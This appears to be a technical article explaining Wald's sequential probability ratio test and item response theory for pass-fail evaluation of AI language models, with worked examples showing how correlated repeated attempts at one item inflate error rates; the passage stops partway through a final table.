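# Random model outputs and repeated attempts in sequential pass-fail tests of AI capability

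## How a sequential pass-fail test works and what it assumes

A sequential pass-fail test decides whether a test-taker's ability lies above or below a fixed bar. The tester asks questions one at a time and stops once the answers favour one verdict strongly enough, so test-takers far above or below the bar need fewer questions than those near it. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s for quality control in factories, and specialists in educational measurement later adopted it for examinations. The method can also reduce the number of questions needed to evaluate AI language models, whose benchmarks often contain thousands.

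The method's main attraction is that the tester chooses the error rates in advance. Those rates are guaranteed only if two assumptions about how the test-taker responds hold. Language models fit both assumptions poorly, because they answer partly at random and evaluators vary the models' settings and run them on the same question many times.

### Items, attempts and the Rasch model

An item is one task or question in the test. An attempt is one run of a model on one item, which a grader marks as a pass or a fail. Two attempts at the same item can have different results because a language model's output is randomly sampled. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. A model's performance on an item is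 therefore naturally described by a probability, p_ij, that model j passes item i on a fresh attempt under fixed settings.

Item response theory, the branch of educational measurement that relates test-takers to questions, predicts this chance from two numbers. One is the test-taker's ability, θ, and the other is the item's difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only their difference counts:

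P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, the passing bar can be set on that scale too.

Researchers now apply the formula to language models with little change. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats language models as the respondents and benchmark questions as the items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the same curve for the probability that a model passes an item on one of several repeated trials. A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies the effect of ability by a discrimination parameter a, so the probability of success rises faster with ability on some items than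 on others. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this two-parameter model.

Before evaluators can test a new model this way, they have to estimate the difficulty of each item. They run a panel of reference models on all the items and fit the item parameters to the resulting grid of passes and fails. This produces a calibrated item bank, a stock of items that each have a known curve. The curves are estimates, but Eggen (2008) notes in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* that adaptive tests always treat the item parameters as estimated precisely enough to count as known.

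### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's (1945) *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* sets out a procedure for choosing between two exact hypotheses. To get two hypotheses from a single bar, the tester picks one ability below it, θ₋, and one above it, θ₊. The range between them is the indifference zone, where the tester accepts either verdict. The tester then sets two error rates, where α is the tolerable chance of a false pass for a model at θ₋ and β is the tolerable chance of a false fail for a model at θ₊.

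The test itself is a running sum that starts at zero. After each response, the tester computes how probable that response was for a model at θ₊ and for a model at θ₋, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds it to the sum. For a pass on item i the addition is ln[P_i(θ₊)/P_i(θ₋)], which is positive. For a fail it is ln[(1 − P_i(θ₊))/(1 − P_i(θ₋))], which is negative. The test then continues or stops by comparing the sum with two limits:

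- at or above ln((1 − β)/α), stop and pass the model;
- at or below ln(β/(1 − α)), stop and fail it;
- anywhere between, give another item.

The limits follow from a short argument that also underlies the analysis of repeated attempts. Each sequence of responses that ends at the upper limit is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable for a model at θ₊ as for a model at θ₋. Adding up these probabilities shows that a model at θ₊ is at least (1 − β)/α times as likely to pass as a model at θ₋. No probability exceeds 1, so the false-pass rate is at most α/(1 − β). With α = β = 0.05, that maximum is 5.3%, slightly above the nominal 5%. The real rate is usually below the nominal one because the test's running sum moves in jumps and tends to land beyond the limit.

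### A worked example: a lead of six

Suppose all the items in the bank are different questions with the same difficulty, b = 0. Suppose also that the bar is at 0, the two abilities are −0.5 and +0.5, and α = β = 0.05.

A model at +0.5 passes each item with probability 0.6225, and a model at −0.5 with probability 0.3775. The ratio of the two is e^0.5, so each pass adds 0.5 to the sum and each fail subtracts 0.5. The limits are ±ln 19, or ±2.94. Five more passes than fails bring the sum to only 2.5, and six bring it to 3.0, so the test stops once passes and fails differ by six.

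The same argument now gives the false-pass rate exactly. Any sequence that ends with six more passes than fails has a likelihood ratio of e^3, about 20.1, so a pass verdict is 20.1 times as probable at +0.5 as at −0.5. By symmetry, the chance of a correct pass at +0.5 equals the chance of a correct fail at −0.5. If x is the false-pass rate, both chances are 1 − x, so 1 − x = 20.1x and x = 4.7%.

The average length of the test is the average final lead of passes over fails divided by the average change in that lead per item. For a model at −0.5, each item lowers the lead by 0.245 on average (0.6225 minus 0.3775). The test ends at −6 in 95.3% of runs and at +6 in the rest, so the final lead averages −5.43 and the average length is about 22 items. A fixed-length test that passed any model with a majority of successes would need roughly 43 items to hold both error rates to 5%.

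The same calculation gives the behaviour of the rule at other abilities.

| True ability | Chance of passing an item | Chance of a pass verdict | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.2% | 12.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 4.7% | 22.2 |
| −0.25 | 0.438 | 18.2% | 30.6 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 36.0 |
| +0.25 | 0.562 | 81.8% | 30.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.622 | 95.3% | 22.2 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 99.8% | 12.9 |

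The guaranteed error rates apply only to models at least 0.5 units above or below the bar. They don't apply in the indifference zone between those points, where a model 0.25 units below the bar passes almost one time in five.

Some of the older literature uses a different scale, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these. Spray and Reckase (1987), in *The Effect of Item Parameter Estimation Error on Decisions*, simulated nearly the same test, with 500 identical items at b = 0 and abilities of ±0.5 among their conditions. Following one convention, they multiplied θ − b by 1.7 inside the exponential. This changes the success probabilities to 0.299 and 0.701 and makes each item more informative. Each response then moves the sum by 0.85, and a lead of four is enough.

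### Classification tests and the forced decision

In Eggen's account, Ferguson first used the SPRT in educational measurement in 1969, to decide whether a student had mastered a subject, and treated all items as equally difficult. In 1983, Reckase combined it with item response theory, so that each item could contribute according to its own curve. The resulting computerized classification test draws items from a calibrated bank and assigns a category instead of a score. *A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test* (Hu, Shih and Chen, 2025) refines the stopping rule for tests that classify each of several abilities separately.

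Adaptive tests of language models have so far tended to measure ability rather than give a pass-fail verdict. The medical-question test in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* updates its estimate of a model's ability after every response and stops when the standard error is small enough or the test reaches a maximum number of items. This design uses items to reach a precision that a pass-fail verdict may not need. Eggen compared the two approaches in simulation, with a bank of 250 mathematics items and a maximum of 25 per test. A rule that stopped once a confidence interval for ability excluded the bar used 15.4 items on average and classified 94.6% of simulated students correctly. An SPRT with a fairly wide indifference zone used 11.4 items and classified 95.2% correctly. With a zone about half as wide, it used 23.2 items and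 classified 95.8% correctly. These accuracies are averages over a whole population of students, many of them far from the bar, so they give little information about accuracy for a candidate close to it.

Unlike the test in Eggen's simulation, Wald's test has no maximum length. It stops eventually with probability 1, but no particular number of items is sure to be enough, and examiners need a limit. The truncated SPRT therefore forces a decision at a set maximum. When the error rates are equal, the usual rule is to decide only by whether the sum is above or below zero.

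Forcing a decision at the maximum number of items reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on how many tests are still undecided. In the worked example, 5.6% of runs for a model at −0.5 remain undecided after 50 items. If a tie counts as a fail, a maximum of 50 raises the false-pass rate from 4.7% to 5.4% and the false-fail rate to 6.6%. With a maximum of 20, about 40% of runs are still undecided, and the false-pass and false-fail rates rise to 9.2% and 18.2%.

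The damage can be larger in a realistic test. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2008) simulated the truncated SPRT on a working bank of 1,136 items, with a maximum of 50 items per test and two abilities only 0.5 apart. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the test failed 16.1% of examinees at the upper ability. Lowering the nominal rate to 0.1% did not help. The actual rate was 16.5%, because the limits were so far apart that almost every test ran to its 50th item and ended in a forced decision.

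The worked example shows why the narrow zone requires so many items. Moving the two abilities to −0.25 and +0.25 halves each step of the sum, so a verdict needs a lead of 12, which takes about 87 items on average for a model at either edge. Fifty items provide too little evidence for this, and changing the threshold cannot make up the difference. When Bartroff and colleagues shifted the threshold for the forced decision until false fails fell to 5%, the share of examinees at the lower ability who passed rose from 16.7% to 39.7%.

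Their preferred remedy, a modified Haybittle-Peto test, compares the likelihood at the current best estimate of ability with the likelihood at a fixed alternative, using thresholds found by simulation. At the upper ability, it kept false fails at 5% and cut the average length from 44.2 items to 24.5. At the lower ability, about 41% still passed wrongly. Finkelman (2003), in *An adaptation of stochastic curtailment to truncate Wald's SPRT*, instead saves items by stopping early when the remaining questions would be unlikely to change the verdict. All of these results concern responses that fit the test's assumptions perfectly, so an evaluator who finds an error rate above the nominal one should first check the maximum length.

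### Where the derivation uses its two assumptions

The sum is a logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and those are probabilities of the whole sequence of responses. For any test-taker at all, the probability of a sequence u₁, u₂, …, u_k breaks up as

P(u₁ | θ) × P(u₂ | θ, u₁) × … × P(u_k | θ, u₁, …, u_{k−1}).

This is the chain rule of probability and requires no assumptions. But the later factors depend on everything that came before, and an item bank doesn't contain those conditional probabilities, only one curve per item.

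Local independence is the assumption that responses are statistically independent once ability and the item parameters are known, so an earlier pass or fail gives no further information about the present response. Each factor P(u_i | θ, u₁, …, u_{i−1}) then simplifies to P(u_i | θ), the sequence probability becomes a product over items, and its logarithm becomes a sum. Every step of ±0.5 in the worked example depends on this assumption. The sixth pass in a row adds as much as the first only if the first five have not raised its probability through something other than ability.

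The fixed-response assumption is that the model's ability and its per-item success probabilities do not change during the test or between calibration and test. The tester relies on this assumption when putting numbers into the product. Every factor contains the same θ, so the model's ability must stay constant from the first item to the last. Each factor also uses the curve from the calibration, so the chance of success on an item must be the same as when the reference panel took it.

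Each assumption can fail while the other holds. If an evaluator raises the temperature halfway through the test, the responses may still be independent of one another, but the second half no longer follows the curves in the bank. Even under fixed settings, a model's ten attempts at one item can violate local independence, because if the model is unusually good at that item for its overall ability, it has the same advantage on every attempt.

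Wald's argument for the limits doesn't require responses to be independent or the pass probability to be constant. It compares the probabilities of whole sequences under two hypotheses and sums over those sequences, which works as long as the tester uses the true likelihood ratio for the whole sequence. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) uses the same identity to compute error probabilities from the log-likelihoods of simulated adaptive tests. So when dependence or drift makes the error rates wrong, the problem is the likelihood the tester computed, and a better one can in principle restore the guarantee without changing the limits.

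Small random errors in the calibration are less of a concern. Spray and Reckase ran 288 sets of simulations, half with exact item parameters and half with parameters that carried the estimation error of a calibration on 2,500 examinees. At a nominal 5%, the average false-pass rate was 3.4% with exact parameters and 3.0% with noisy ones. They note that they treated the calibration group's abilities as known, which understates the error in practice. The simulated errors also scattered around the true values, so some items looked too hard and others too easy. A change that makes every item easier at once is a different problem because it shifts all the terms of the sum in the same direction.

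### Why adaptive choice of items breaks neither assumption

Most computerized tests choose each item based on the responses so far, for efficiency. Under the Rasch model, when comparing abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, a pass on an item of difficulty 2 adds 0.88 to the sum, but a model near the bar rarely passes such an item, and a fail subtracts only 0.12. For a model at −0.5, this item provides on average less than half as much evidence as an item at the bar. Spray, Abdel-fattah and colleagues (1997), in *Unidimensional Approximations for a Computerized Classification Test*, describe a test that needs fewer items than a paper examination because it aims them at the passing score. Nydick (2014), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test and Binary Item Response Models*, finds this too simple, because the best item also depends on the examinee's ability, and obtains shorter tests by choosing items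 that maximize the expected likelihood ratio at the current ability estimate.

Choosing each item based on the previous response can seem to violate independence, because the first response predicts the second even when the model's ability is fixed and known. For example, a test might start with an item of difficulty b = 0, then give an item at b = 1 after a pass or b = −1 after a fail. A model with ability −0.5 would pass its second item with probability 0.18 after a pass and 0.62 after a fail.

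The first response affects the next only through the choice of item. Once that item is given, the first response provides no further information about the next, and local independence concerns only responses to given items. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolve the paradox by splitting the probability of a response record into two factors. One describes the selection of items and does not involve ability. The other is the usual product of response probabilities over items. The selection factor cancels in the likelihood ratio, so the tester adds up the same terms as in a test with a fixed order. Bartroff and colleagues derive the same product directly from the fact that, given the past responses, the next response follows the curve of whichever item the rule has picked.

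The fixed-response assumption also still holds, because choosing a different item changes which curve applies but doesn't change the curves themselves or the ability. The one condition is that the rule for choosing items must use only past responses. If an evaluator runs several items and looks at the results before deciding which to enter in the test, the choice of item depends on its outcome, and the cancellation no longer works.

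If a rule can choose any item based on what has happened so far, it can in principle choose the same item again. Examinations for people rarely allow this because the examinee would remember the question, and most adaptive tests pick only unused items. The mathematics does allow repeats. One of the theorems of Bartroff and colleagues covers experiments that the tester can repeat at will, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* allows repeated items from a national science assessment in its simulated test. The latter paper states that a repeated item must yield a fresh response, independent of the others once the test-taker's state is known.

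Separate runs of a language model on the same item under fixed settings can easily be independent given p_ij, the model's own chance of passing that item. That is enough to treat the number of passes in repeated trials as a binomial count, as *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* does. The SPRT needs a stronger condition, independence given only θ and b, which repeated runs meet only if p_ij equals the value on the Rasch curve.

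## Why attempts at one item are correlated

Two language models of equal ability can have very different chances of passing the same item. One may have been trained on a near copy of the problem, while the other tends to misread a phrase in it. Such departures from the Rasch curve persist across attempts, so repeated attempts at an item are correlated.

### Independent draws from an unknown probability

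A fresh attempt starts from the same prompt, model weights and settings, with nothing from earlier attempts in its context. Two such attempts differ only in the random numbers the software uses to draw tokens. If those numbers are independent, so are the results. A model with p_ij = 0.7 passes its next attempt with probability 0.7 whether it passed the last ten or failed them all. An attempt isn't fresh if it can use feedback from an earlier one or if the provider returns a stored copy of an old response.

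The evaluator, however, doesn't know p_ij. In the earlier bank of different items that all have difficulty b = 0, the curve gives a model exactly at the bar a 50% chance on every item. Suppose its actual chance is 0.7 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half. The average is still 0.5, as the calibration predicts, and the model passes its first attempt at a randomly chosen item half the time. But a pass raises the probability that the item is favourable from 50% to 70%, so the chance of a second pass on the same item is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. After five passes in a row, the chance of a sixth is 0.69, but a test that assumes local independence would still use 0.5.

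The correlation between two attempts follows from the spread of p_ij. Let s be the mean success probability over the items in question, and p the model's probability on one of them. Given p, both attempts succeed with probability p², so over all the items both succeed with probability E(p²). Independent attempts would both succeed with probability s². The difference, E(p²) − s², is the covariance of the two results, and it is also the variance of p. A single pass-fail result with mean s has variance s(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives

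correlation = Var(p) / (s(1 − s)).

In the example, p is always 0.2 away from its mean, so Var(p) is 0.04. Since s(1 − s) is 0.25, the correlation is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same formula for repeated sampling from a language model.

This correlation can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative. It is zero only if the model has the same chance of passing every item in the group. It is 1 if the model always passes some items and always fails the rest, so that every p is 0 or 1. A second attempt at an item then adds no information. A model at temperature zero comes close to this, because it mostly reproduces the same response.

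### The effective number of attempts

People in the same household tend to give similar answers to surveys, so survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of correlation. Bay and Yearick apply it to language models, treating each item as a household and the attempts at it as the household's members.

Suppose a model makes m attempts at one item, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of passes is the sum of m variances, each s(1 − s), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρs(1 − s). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the proportion of passes:

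s(1 − s) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

For independent attempts, it would be s(1 − s)/m. The correlated attempts are therefore as informative about the mean as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of attempts = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

At the example's correlation of ρ = 0.16, ten attempts are equivalent to 4.1 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 5.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 6.25 here.

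| Correlation ρ | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.16 | 1.72 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a small correlation matters when there are many attempts. At ρ = 0.01, five attempts lose almost none of their value, but a hundred lose about half. Bay and Yearick show that the formula remains exact when some pairs of attempts are more correlated than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation over all pairs and every attempt has the same chance of success.

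The formula concerns how precisely the attempts estimate the model's average success rate over items of this kind. If an evaluator wants to know only p_ij for a single item, all m attempts count in full, because they are independent given p_ij. They count for less when the evaluator uses the item as evidence about the model's ability. The formula does not apply to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because pass@k depends on the whole distribution of p and not only on its variance.

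### Two readings of an item probability

The difference between p_ij and the value on the curve corresponds to an old question in educational measurement. If item response theory gives a student a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, what is random? Holland (1990) discusses two answers, which he calls the "stochastic subject" and the random sampling interpretations.

In the stochastic-subject interpretation, the randomness is in the person. For example, a student given the same question repeatedly might get it right 60% of the time. Lord and Novick based their 1968 textbook on test theory on this idea, and called the distribution of a person's hypothetical repeated responses the propensity distribution. Real people don't provide such repetitions. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) points out that they learn, get tired and become familiar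 with the test, so their answers aren't independent.

Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, repeating this many times. Mr. Brown is unsure of his opinion, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable ones is his probability of a favourable answer. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the brainwashing is there to make the answers independent, so that a long-run frequency has a meaning. They add that nobody can make a long run of truly independent observations on one unit in the real world, although throws of a die come close enough.

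Repeated sampling from a language model is about as close to independent trials under identical conditions as rolling a die. Each new context contains no trace of the previous attempt, the weights don't change, and an evaluator can repeat the question ten thousand times. Evaluators can therefore routinely run the thought experiment about Mr. Brown on a model, and the result is an estimate of p_ij.

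In the random sampling interpretation, the randomness comes from the choice of person. A probability of 60% means that 60% of the people with a certain ability would answer the question correctly, though each of them might be certain to get it right or certain to get it wrong. The curve then describes a population and need not hold for any individual member. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the related argument that measurement models for differences between people don't apply to individuals.

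Calibration of an item bank relies on this second interpretation whenever each reference model answers each item once. Suppose 60% of the reference models at some ability pass an item. Each model might have a 60% chance of passing on every attempt, or 60% of the models might always pass and the other 40% always fail. With only one response per model, these two cases look the same and give the same fitted curve. But the correlation between repeated attempts, given ability and difficulty, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

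The second interpretation also requires a population to draw from, which is hard to define for language models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Many entries were modified or merged versions of a small number of base models. A curve fitted to such a set of models partly reflects which model families have the most entries, and a new model from another family may depart from it on many items.

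Georg Rasch stated his model as three assumptions in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966). First, each encounter between a subject and an item has its own probability of a correct answer. Second, the odds of a correct answer are the product of a subject factor and an item factor, whose logarithms are written here as θ and −b. Third, all answers are independent given the parameters. Fresh attempts by a language model satisfy the first assumption almost by construction, and the third if the parameters include p_ij itself. The second is the weak one for repeated attempts, because it does not allow for a model that is unusually good or bad at one item.

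### Total and residual correlation

The value of Var(p)/(s(1 − s)) depends on which items the variance covers. Over a whole benchmark, p varies mainly because some items are easy and others are hard. The formula then gives the total correlation, which is the correlation between two attempts at the same item when the evaluator knows nothing about the item. Among items of one known difficulty, p varies only because of the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, and the formula gives the residual correlation.

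Only the residual correlation is a problem for a calibrated test. Suppose half the items in a bank have difficulty −1.5 and half have +1.5, and a model at θ = 0 follows the Rasch curve exactly. It passes the easy items with probability 0.82 and the hard ones with probability 0.18, so the total correlation over the whole bank is 0.40. But the tester knows which items are easy and uses a pass probability of 0.82 for every attempt at an easy item. The residual correlation is then zero, and ten passes in ten attempts at an easy item are ten independent pieces of evidence.

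Now suppose this model also has individual strengths and weaknesses that create a residual correlation of 0.16 at both difficulties. The two parts combine according to the rule

total = D + (1 − D) × residual,

where D is the part due to difficulty, here 0.40. The total rises to 0.50. An evaluator who put the total into the formula for the effective number would value ten attempts at 1.8 independent ones, when in a calibrated test they are worth 4.1. In the earlier case, with no residual correlation, the same mistake would reduce ten fully informative attempts to 2.2.

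The total is the right figure for a test without calibration, where the difficulty of each task is unknown. If an evaluator draws tasks at random, runs each several times and compares the overall success rate with a threshold, repeated successes on an easy task look like independent ones.

Calibration errors also add to the residual correlation. If an item is easier than its estimated difficulty, every attempt at it is more likely to pass than the curve implies. Spray and Reckase found that random calibration errors did little harm, but in their test such errors could average out over many items. Repeated attempts at a single item all share the same error. Near the bar, errors in b with a standard deviation of 0.2 units move p by about 0.05, which is enough to create a residual correlation of 0.01.

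The probability p_ij might also change between sessions, for example because a provider has updated its software. Attempts at the same item would then be more alike within a session than across sessions. Such a change, which is unrelated to the item bank, violates the fixed-response assumption, and an evaluator can measure it separately by repeating the whole session.

### Measured correlations

Total correlations are high in the largest samples of repeated attempts in this literature. Bay and Yearick analysed published records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models on grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) mathematics problems. The last column shows the most that attempts at one problem, however many, can be worth for estimating the benchmark average.

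| Benchmark | Model | Mean success rate | Total correlation (95% interval) | Upper limit on effective attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 1.6 |

So for this purpose, ten thousand attempts at one problem give about as much information as two independent ones. These figures include the effect of difficulty, so they don't show how much correlation would remain in a calibrated test. The rule for combining the two parts implies only that the average residual correlation across items can't exceed the total correlation. For the last row, that average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.61.

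Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation between sessions from five sessions of 256 attempts each on 500 MATH problems, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at temperature 0.8. They measured how much each problem's success rate varied between sessions and subtracted the variation expected from chance. The remaining correlation was 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). For a problem that the model passes half the time, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points in p_ij between sessions. With this correlation, 256 attempts give about as much information about p_ij as 217 independent ones. This is good evidence that p_ij is stable when the model and its settings are fixed. The result doesn't cover hosted models, whose providers can change the serving software without notice.

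All of these models are small or old by current standards, since Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 in 2024. Newer measurements vary more. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports total correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for more recent models on LeetCode programming problems at temperature 0.3. For a given problem, it found no sign that one run's result depended on another's.

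Results for GPT-5.1 were much less consistent from run to run. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested it with tools on 200 multiple-choice questions about a geochemical simulator, and ran each question four times. The model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 118 questions, or 59%. Each of these questions has an estimated variance between runs of at least 0.25, so the average over all questions is at least 0.59 × 0.25, or about 0.15. The overall variance of a pass-fail result is at most 0.25, so at least 59% of it is between runs of the same question, and the total correlation is at most about 0.41. An evaluator can't assume that a correlation measured on one benchmark holds on another, even for recent models.

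*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence that p_ij is stable. It used 50 responses by the model Qwen3-8B to every item of six benchmarks, split each item's responses at random into two blocks of 25, and compared the distributions of answers in the two blocks using a measure that is zero when they are identical. With 20 responses from each block, the average difference within an item was between 0.008 and 0.100, depending on the benchmark. Blocks from different items differed more on all six benchmarks. This supports stable differences between items, but it can't rule out drift over time, because the random split means drift would have affected both blocks equally.

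None of these studies estimated the residual correlation, the figure a calibrated sequential test needs. Estimating it requires repeated attempts at items with calibrated difficulties.

### Why single responses cannot reveal the residual correlation

Developers of adaptive tests do check local independence, but usually on data with one response per model and item. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present ATLAS, an adaptive test calibrated on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each of five benchmarks, they used 3,467 to 4,680 models to calibrate 627 to 5,600 items. They then checked local independence with Yen's Q3, a standard statistic in educational testing. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the models. A residual is the response minus the probability on the curve, so it is positive after a pass and negative after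 a fail. Q3 is positive for a pair of items if models that do unexpectedly well on one also do unexpectedly well on the other.

The average Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011 on the five benchmarks. An average near zero is weak evidence because positive and negative values can cancel, but large values were also rare. After an adjustment for the average, the share of item pairs above 0.20, a common threshold for concern, ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues attribute these pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well.

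Hardy and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from leaderboard data. They compared six possible structures of ability, from a single general factor to combinations of general and benchmark-specific factors, and none fully explained the dependence between items. The two results are partly compatible. Li and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately and reported the size of the dependence, while Hardy and colleagues modelled several benchmarks together and tested for any dependence left over. With thousands of models, such a test can detect correlations too small to affect a verdict much. The disagreement matters for tests that use many different questions once each, especially if the question bank contains groups of near-identical questions.

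Neither result applies to repeated attempts at the same item. Suppose each model's chance of passing each item is 0.2 above or below the curve, with a separate coin toss deciding the direction for every combination of model and item. A model's deviation from the curve on one item is then unrelated to its deviation on any other, and Q3 is zero apart from chance variation. Yet two attempts at the same item have a correlation of 0.16 where the curve gives 0.5. Q3 would be just as close to zero if every model always passed or always failed each item, but the residual correlation between attempts at the same item would then be 1.

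More models or more items wouldn't reveal the residual correlation between attempts at one item, because a single pass-fail response has only one parameter, its mean, and the calibration already uses this to fit the curve. For the same reason, if a model's deviations on different items are unrelated, the correlation matters only when an evaluator repeats an item, and a test that gives each item once can safely use the fitted curve.

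Two recent studies of evaluation design describe the same limitation in terms of variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks that use language models as judges, used three runs for each combination of system, item and judge, because with only one run the combination's specific effect can't be separated from random noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same problem for AI agents, where the combination also includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Separating the effect from the noise would take repeated runs of the same combination and, ideally, repeated grading, because an inconsistent grader also makes results vary.

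Two attempts per item are enough for a basic estimate of a model's residual correlation. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the probability P on the curve from both results and multiplies the two residuals. The estimate is the average of these products over many items, divided by the average of P(1 − P). It resembles Q3, except that both responses come from the same item.

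## What happens to the error rates when attempts are counted as items

An evaluator with a short item bank may want to run each item several times and count every result as a separate response in the sequential test. If the attempts are correlated, the test passes more weak models and fails more strong ones than its nominal error rates allow.

In the worked example, the test stops once passes and fails differ by six. One model in the example has ability −0.5 and passes 37.75% of attempts on average. With one attempt per item, the test wrongly passes this model 4.7% of the time.

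### Items that the model always passes or always fails

Suppose the model makes m attempts at each item and the residual correlation is 1, its maximum. The model then always passes 37.75% of the items and always fails the others, so each item moves the lead by m in one direction. With two attempts per item, the test reaches a lead of six as soon as passed items outnumber failed ones by three. In general, the required lead in items, K, is 6/m rounded up.

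This is the gambler's-ruin problem, which asks how likely a gambler is to win a certain amount before losing a certain amount. Take any sequence of items that ends in a pass verdict and swap its passes and fails. The swapped sequence ends in a fail verdict. If p is the chance of passing an item, the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^K times as probable as the original, because it has K more fails than passes instead of K more passes than fails. Fail verdicts are therefore ((1 − p)/p)^K times as probable as pass verdicts. Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

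false-pass rate = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

Here (1 − p)/p is 0.6225/0.3775, or 1.65.

| Attempts per item (m) | Required lead in items (K) | False-pass rate | Average number of items | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.7% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 18.2% | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 26.9% | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.9% | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 26.9% | 3.8 | 14.9 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 37.8% | 1 | 6 |

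By symmetry, a model at +0.5 wrongly fails at the same rates. Running every item twice nearly quadruples both error rates. With six or more attempts per item, the first item determines the verdict, so the false-pass rate is the chance that the model can do that item.

Real models can come close to this pattern. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. That figure includes the effect of difficulty, so it is more relevant to uncalibrated tests than to calibrated ones.

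### Partly correlated attempts

A model usually passes some items on some attempts and fails them on others. The beta-binomial model is a convenient way to describe this. It assumes that the success probability varies across items according to a beta distribution with parameters u and v. The mean success probability is u/(u + v), and the correlation between attempts on the same item is ρ = 1/(u + v + 1). A mean of 0.3775 and a correlation of 0.5 give u = 0.3775 and v = 0.6225.

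After k passes in a row on one item, the chance of another pass is (u + k)/(u + v + k). The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.378, and each of the next five, if all earlier ones succeeded, with probabilities 0.689, 0.793, 0.844, 0.876 and 0.896. The chance of six straight passes is the product, 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, it would be 0.3775^6, or 0.29%. The weak model is 47 times as likely to pass the whole test on its first item as it would be with independent attempts. Six straight fails are also more common, at 34.6% instead of 5.8%. Together, these two outcomes would end almost half of all tests after six attempts at a single item.

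With two attempts per item, the overall false-pass rate has a simple formula. A pass and a fail on the same item cancel out, so only double passes and double fails move the lead. If s is the mean success rate, their probabilities are

- both pass: s² + ρs(1 − s);
- both fail: (1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s).

The model passes the test once its double passes outnumber its double fails by three. The gambler's-ruin formula applies with K = 3 and with (1 − p)/p replaced by the probability of a double fail divided by the probability of a double pass. The result depends on the distribution of success probabilities only through the mean and the correlation.

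With more attempts per item, the shape of the distribution also matters. The last two columns of the next table assume a beta distribution, and the second of these is for a test that repeats its first item until it reaches a verdict.

| Residual correlation | 2 attempts per item | 5 attempts per item | All attempts on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 17.6% |
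| 0.16 | 7.1% | 12.4% | 28.0% |
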